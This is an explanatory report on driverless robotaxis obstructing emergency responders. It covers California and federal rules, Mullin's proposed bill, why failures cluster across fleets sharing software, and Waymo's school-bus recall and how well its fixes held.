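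Since July 1, California police have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* instead. The officer records the alleged violation, time, place and licence plate, then leaves the notice in the car or sends it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car's driving seemed dangerous. The section that creates the notice sets no fine. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, an interviewee acknowledged the complaint that the notice may be "just some bookkeeping" but argued that what matters is what happens next.

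The department can reduce a company's fleet, shrink its operational design domain, cut its hours or require a person in the car. It can suspend a permit with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the cars pose "an imminent hazard". The November freeway order used that phrase, which is the regulation's test for imposing a restriction without notice. A company can demand a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department may also immediately suspend cars under an open recall of their driving software, but it has not done so with Waymo's cars over the flood recall.

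The freeway ban is the clearest example so far of the department using its new powers. Since July, the department does not appear to have restricted any company's permit for blocking a fire engine or ambulance.

Losing freeway access probably hurts Waymo far more than any plausible fine would. But a regulator is unlikely to shrink a fleet because one car delayed a fire engine for two minutes, so most individual obstructions go unpenalized under this system. A charge for each incident could change that.

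San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed charging robotaxi companies when a car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. ABC7 San Francisco described the charge as a fine, but Chan called it a "cost recovery fee". In July 2026 the city attorney was still drafting the measure, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect later in the year. The city does not appear to have begun charging the fee.

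A fee that recovers only the city's costs might be very small. If a four-person crew costs a hypothetical $100 an hour per person and loses ten minutes, the company would owe about $67. The fee wouldn't account for the danger to the person waiting for the crew. It could still be useful if the city had to record each incident to charge for it, because those records would provide the reliable count that San Francisco lacks.

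### The federal letter and what followed

In the July 8 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that a car that can't interact safely with responders is a danger to the public. He called on companies to put resources into the problem immediately, and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

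Morrison's refusal to accept emergency scenes as rare "edge cases" could help NHTSA in a recall dispute. The agency can order a recall if a vehicle violates a federal standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system drives, so NHTSA would have to prove a defect. A company could argue that emergency scenes are too rare for the risk to be unreasonable. Morrison has rejected that argument in writing, although his letter wouldn't bind a court.

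The letter does not bind companies either. Fischer notes that it names no company and sets no performance standard. Axios considered Waymo the obvious target and reported that NHTSA had not opened an investigation, though it often does so over similar concerns. Waymo declined to comment.

Three weeks later, NHTSA announced a package of measures for automated vehicles. It included a public docket for comments on the first update of federal guidance since 2017. The topics include interactions with emergency responders and remote assistance. The agency also committed $5 million to a three-year project to gather data for national performance standards. At about the same time, Morrison told Reuters that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

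The letter probably prompted little of this, because the press release that accompanied it, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, already listed the guidance and the standards as work in progress. Guidance is voluntary, and if the standards depend on the three-year project, they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2029. The rest of the package mostly made it easier to put driverless cars on the road.

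Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published what was discussed or promised at the July meetings, and no federal investigation into robotaxis blocking responders appears to have followed. NHTSA can act quickly, and it opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The closest thing to a federal result is Waymo's November recall, which followed a collision and concerned officers directing traffic by hand.

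### Mullin's bill

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies just south of San Francisco, wants to turn the letter's demands into law. He announced his bill outside a San Francisco fire station on July 28. It resembles California's rules but differs in some important details, which appear in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026):

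| Duty | California's rules, in force | Mullin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A person picks up within 30 seconds | The company responds within 30 seconds |
| Area order | The company directs its fleet within two minutes of receiving the order | Cars comply within two minutes of its issue, for up to 72 hours, and officials can renew it |
| Information for responders | A plan, updated every year | A guide and a short rescue sheet, both on a public federal website |
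| Penalty | Restriction, suspension or loss of the permit | Federal civil penalties |

The bill's area order would be much stricter, because it applies to what the cars do and the time limit starts when the official issues the notice. The federal statute the bill relies on allows penalties of up to $21,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and counts each vehicle separately. If fifty cars violated one order, it could cost their operator more than $1 million.

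Other parts would take years. The Secretary of Transportation would have two years to write a minimum standard for how responders contact, move and disable the cars. Companies would then have a year to comply, and the secretary could give cars already on the road another year. A fire crew might have to wait four years for a standard procedure that works on every company's cars.

An earlier Mullin bill in the U.S. Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, covers data reporting, including data on unplanned stoppages. It also has a section on making data public, starting 120 days after enactment.

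Mullin's emergency bill doesn't appear to have passed the House. Fischer suggested that lawmakers could add its requirements to a large transport funding bill, because the existing funding law was due to expire on September 30. If Congress doesn't pass the emergency bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, Mullin will have to reintroduce it.

### One national standard or local control

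Operators have a good argument for national rules. Waymo uses the same software in Phoenix and Atlanta, and a company that serves 15 metropolitan areas could face 15 different procedures for an area order. A common procedure would also help responders, who would need to learn only one way to stop and move any company's car.

San Francisco's leaders support Mullin's bill. At the announcement, the city's fire chief said driverless cars often divert firefighters and paramedics from their work, according to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie, who generally backs the industry, also spoke in favour of the bill. KQED (2026) reports that after the July 4 traffic jams, he had asked the state's transportation secretary for standards requiring companies to prove their cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic.

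The disagreement is over whether federal rules should set a minimum or replace state rules. Mullin's bill calls its standard a minimum and contains no clause overriding state law. In a July letter to Congress that Fischer quotes, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead asked for a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws", combined with mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

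The danger for cities is that the federal government could override state rules before it has equally specific replacements. Cities have little direct control over robotaxis. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, so an Austin council committee couldn't make Waymo attend its meeting about the blocked ambulance. San Francisco has no vote on permits, but state law now lets its dispatchers order a fleet out of an area and its firefighters drive a stopped car away. If a federal programme overrode those rules, the city would again depend on the companies' goodwill during emergencies.

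A national standard could also be too narrow. The Streetsblog USA opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that federal tests should cover situations in which ordinary traffic rules conflict with an officer's directions. Companies would have to show what their cars do when the software's confidence drops, and define exactly what a remote worker may authorise. Such behaviour would be harder to test than braking distance, but regulators could start with a few common situations, such as an officer waving traffic through a red light or a fire engine approaching a car halfway through a turn.

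## Why errors come in groups, and whether software fixes hold

A company installs the same software in all its robotaxis, so one driving test would cover thousands of cars, and those cars are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Human drivers are tired, impatient or inexperienced in different ways, so when one freezes in front of a fire engine, the next usually doesn't. Robotaxis also share a mobile network and a pool of remote staff, so they can get stuck at the same time even when they are miles apart.

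### The same average, a much worse evening

Suppose a company has N cars in a city, and each has a chance p of being stuck at 6 p.m. on a given day. The average number stuck is N × p, however their failures are related. The spread around that average depends on the correlation ρ between any two cars, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each car contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance, and each of its N − 1 pairings with another car adds ρ times that amount. The variance of the number stuck is therefore

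N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If each of 800 cars has a 1 percent chance (p) of being stuck, eight are stuck on average. If the cars fail independently, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and 20 or more would be stuck at once only about once in 12 years. If the correlation between failures (ρ) is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 25.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can mean that many cars get stuck at once. For example, a shared cause could leave about 87 cars stuck on one evening in eleven and none on the other ten. In the extreme case, where ρ is 1, all 800 cars stop on one evening in a hundred. The average in both cases is still eight stuck cars per evening.

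An emergency planner who knew only the average might arrange for enough people to move a dozen cars. That would nearly always be enough for the independent fleet, but nowhere near enough in the extreme case, which would come three or four times a year. Past records could also be falsely reassuring, because about three months in four would pass with no stuck cars.

A larger fleet makes this worse. With 8,000 cars, the average number of failures rises to 80. The standard deviation is about 9 if the cars fail independently, but about 250 if ρ is 0.1.

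No operator seems to have published an estimate of ρ, which varies with which shared causes occur and how often. But a city could estimate it from daily counts of stuck cars by comparing their variance with the variance expected if cars got stuck independently. Monthly totals, which California collects for shorter stops, don't show when many cars got stuck on the same evening.

### One correction for every car

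Shared software also has a large advantage. A company can correct every car it owns within days, whereas correcting one human driver does nothing for the others.

The cars don't learn from a mistake by themselves. Somebody has to notice it, find the cause, change the software, test the change and send it out. The same process can spread a new fault to every car.

The best-documented test of whether such corrections work concerns stopped school buses. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* notes. As at an emergency scene, a robotaxi has to interpret flashing lights and stay still while people walk nearby. The rule is much clearer than most rules at a fire, and many of Austin's buses have cameras that record cars passing them.

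### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses between May and November 11, 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report about one incident. In that incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it. In Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

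NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included features to stop the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

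After engineers changed one part of the software, a different feature, meant to prevent obstruction, made the cars move when they should have stayed still. Trying to make robotaxis clear the road faster for ambulances could cause similar errors.

Waymo traced the fault in October and decided on October 30 to release a fix outside its normal schedule. The new software prioritized staying stopped for the bus over moving out of its way. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first event it attributes to the fault, on September 22. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, when all of them already had the update. Waymo reported no collisions.

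Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took 12 days.

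That can't explain the later incidents. The district counted 20 by December 5 and 24 by about mid-January, and had issued 25 tickets by early March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another incident on March 25. The rate fell from about five a month in the autumn to fewer than two a month over the winter, so the update probably helped but didn't solve the problem.

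Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." He said Waymo knew about the violations because it had paid every ticket on time. At a meeting in November, the company refused the district's request to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off hours.

Philip Koopman, the critic who blamed the blackout stalls on management, thinks human drivers do much better. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymos in Austin with roughly 7,000 by human drivers in an area of 700,000 people, or 12 per 100 Waymos and about one per 100 residents. But a Waymo drives about five times as far in a week as an average driver, and adjusting for that would reduce the gap to a factor of two or three. Even then, these figures don't show that Waymo was better than human drivers.

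Koopman also cites Pickford's figure that 98 percent of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because if only about one driver in 100 gets such a ticket at all, most ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing.

### The query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the rollout, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny, which read the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that the agency found "a large number" of reported incidents, most of them after November 17, 2025. The total is not public, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

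The best-known cases don't add up to a majority. All six Atlanta cases happened by November 11, and at most 11 of the 25 Austin tickets came after the rollout began, so NHTSA must have counted other incidents, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

A majority of incidents coming after the update also doesn't show that it had no effect. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the rollout ended, while roughly eight months of school followed before the query. If the monthly number of incidents had stayed the same, about 80 percent would have come after the rollout. A figure of 60 percent would suggest an improvement and 95 percent a deterioration, and "a majority" could mean either.

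Waymo replied in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026." About five of those eight months were school months. At the autumn rate, Austin alone would have issued about 25 tickets in that time, so the improvement is probably real. But Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders catching violations, which makes the lack of citations there much less informative.

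It is also unclear why the citations stopped. Waymo may have improved the software again, changed its remote staff's instructions, or kept cars away from buses at certain times. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. That is a reasonable subject to raise, because the recall form describes one correction and the cars may have had many more releases since.

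### Why a correction can fail

Engineers may correct the wrong fault, or only one of several. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, because many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. At least one Atlanta incident happened in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin had counted 20 incidents by early December. Waymo's diagnosis was probably right for only some of the cases.

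Tests can also leave out the conditions that cause failures. Waymo sent out its November correction after what it called successful validation, but those tests did not expose the remaining problem. In December the company worked with the Austin district to record different light patterns and conditions on the district's buses, which suggests that the earlier tests covered too few of them.

A correction may work in one situation and fail in a slightly different one. A car trained to wait behind a bus may not wait when the bus faces it across a five-lane road, or when the car turns out of a side street in front of the bus. This may be why Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company updated their software in June. Emergency scenes vary much more, since a fire crew can leave its engine, hoses and cones almost anywhere.

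The software can also correctly stop the car and request help, but get a wrong answer from a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the Austin incident of January 12, 2026. An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

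Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo, so human drivers can also make the same mistake within a minute of each other. The agent may have seen other cars pass and taken that to mean the road was clear, though investigators have not said so.

Better training might prevent some wrong answers, but asking the question at all seems risky, because a mistaken "No" could lead to a child being hurt, while waiting for the bus would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. The software could stop the car from passing while its cameras showed a stop arm, whatever the agent said. A month before this incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo when remote staff may let a car pass a stopped bus.

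### How much of this is a failure of learned models

It is tempting to blame learned models for everything robotaxis do wrong, but many of the incidents have other causes:

| Main cause | Incidents | Probable role of learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or prediction | Cars driving through caution tape, over hoses and into closed freeway lanes; the Cruise collision with a fire truck | Large |
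| Programmed caution | Cars freezing in front of flashing lights; cars waiting for confirmation at dark signals | Indirect, because a model's low confidence may trigger a response that engineers chose |
| Staffing | Unanswered requests and hotline calls in the San Francisco blackout; the wrong answer about the school bus | Small |
| Infrastructure | The power cut in San Francisco; the overloaded network that Cruise blamed in North Beach | None known |

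Several incidents belong in more than one row. The blackout incident resulted from a power cut, a cautious rule and too few staff, and would have been far less serious if any one of these had been absent. The San Antonio flood incident doesn't fit any row well, because the car detected the water and still drove in. Baidu hasn't explained the Wuhan stall, so it can't be assigned to a row.

Tandon and colleagues sort incidents only by what failed inside the car, so their scheme has no category for a remote worker who doesn't answer or a network that fails. It therefore leads people towards better driving software as the fix, even when adding staff or suspending the service earlier might have helped more.

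The public record suggests that recognition failures mostly send individual cars into places they shouldn't be, while the largest stalls generally have causes other than perception. Learned models can still produce clusters of errors, because every car that reaches the same scene may misread it in the same way. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, but cars elsewhere carried on normally. A shortage of remote staff, by contrast, can hold up cars across a whole city.

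It is harder to tell whether the school bus errors came from trained or hand-written software. Waymo blamed a release that changed the prediction software, which developers usually train on data, but the rule about not impeding other vehicles may have been written by hand. The fault could have come from the interaction between the two.

Koopman speculates that Waymo had switched to a single end-to-end network, and predicts that such systems will do well in ordinary traffic but be "unruly" to correct in rare cases. A stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, and a network may have few examples to learn the difference from. This is plausible, but Koopman says he doesn't know the root cause, and Waymo has not confirmed the switch.

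His argument about mileage is stronger. Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles with older software, so those miles can't show that a new release handles school buses correctly. They are better evidence about common crashes, since many releases in a row have had low crash rates. But a release can keep the average crash rate low and still introduce dangerous behavior in a rare situation.

### Testing for emergencies before release

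In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says it has fixed a fault. Operators have several ways to test for rare events but publish little about how well these methods work.

The cheapest is simulation. Engineers replay a recorded encounter with the new software in control, then change the details, such as the position of the bus, the rhythm of its lights or the moment a child steps out. If the software passes n independent tests without failing, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in such tests is below about

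3 / n

The software would have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. The tests must also differ in ways that matter, because passing 3,000 near-copies of one bus stop is little evidence that the software can handle another. Simulators also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of, and smoke, crowds and improvising police officers are hard to simulate. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for all its simulations and tests concerning school buses, but the answers do not appear to be public.

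Most of these simulations model one car. To find failures that come in groups, an operator has to simulate the fleet, including its staff and network. It could replay the December blackout with twice as many cars and see how long the queue for remote help becomes. This simulation would need much less detail than one of a street.

Drills can reveal what a simulator leaves out. A school district could park a real bus on a closed road and watch autonomous cars approach it from every direction, and a fire department could do the same with an engine and hoses. Koopman wants federal safety standards to include such tests for school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but it would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and make it easier to order a recall. Drills can expose a common mistake in an afternoon, but they are nearly useless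 for measuring one that happens once in 1,000 encounters.

A staged release can also miss a rare fault. In the autumn of 2025, Austin recorded a little over one Waymo violation a week. If a tenth of the cars there had received an update that did nothing, they would still have had nearly a nine in ten chance of a first week without a violation, and the company could have mistaken that week for evidence that the update worked.

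Counting every encounter with a stopped bus, including those that went well, would show sooner whether a software fix holds. Waymo could do this because its cars record what they detect, and it could delay the next stage until it had enough encounters. No stage would be long enough to collect enough encounters with large fires or earthquakes.

The remaining option is to limit the number of cars. If people can clear C cars an hour from the streets, the city can tolerate blockages for T hours, and a share f of the fleet needs clearing by hand in the worst event, then the fleet should have no more than

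C × T / f

cars. During the blackout, just over 60 of 829 Waymos needed manual retrieval, or about 7.5 percent. If crews could clear 20 cars an hour and had two hours, the limit would be about 530 cars. If half the fleet needed clearing after an earthquake, it would be 80. The answer depends almost entirely on f, which nobody knows for a disaster that hasn't happened.

No regulator seems to set fleet limits this way. Cruise agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet in 2023 in response to a crash, and there is no good evidence on how much this reduced the risk of a mass stall. A limit also keeps cars with a good crash record off the road every day to reduce the damage on a few days.

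A narrower limit would disrupt service less. Koopman wanted Waymo to exclude stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it could show school districts that the problem was solved, or at least to put safety drivers in cars near the buses. Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so Waymo could have located many of the buses.
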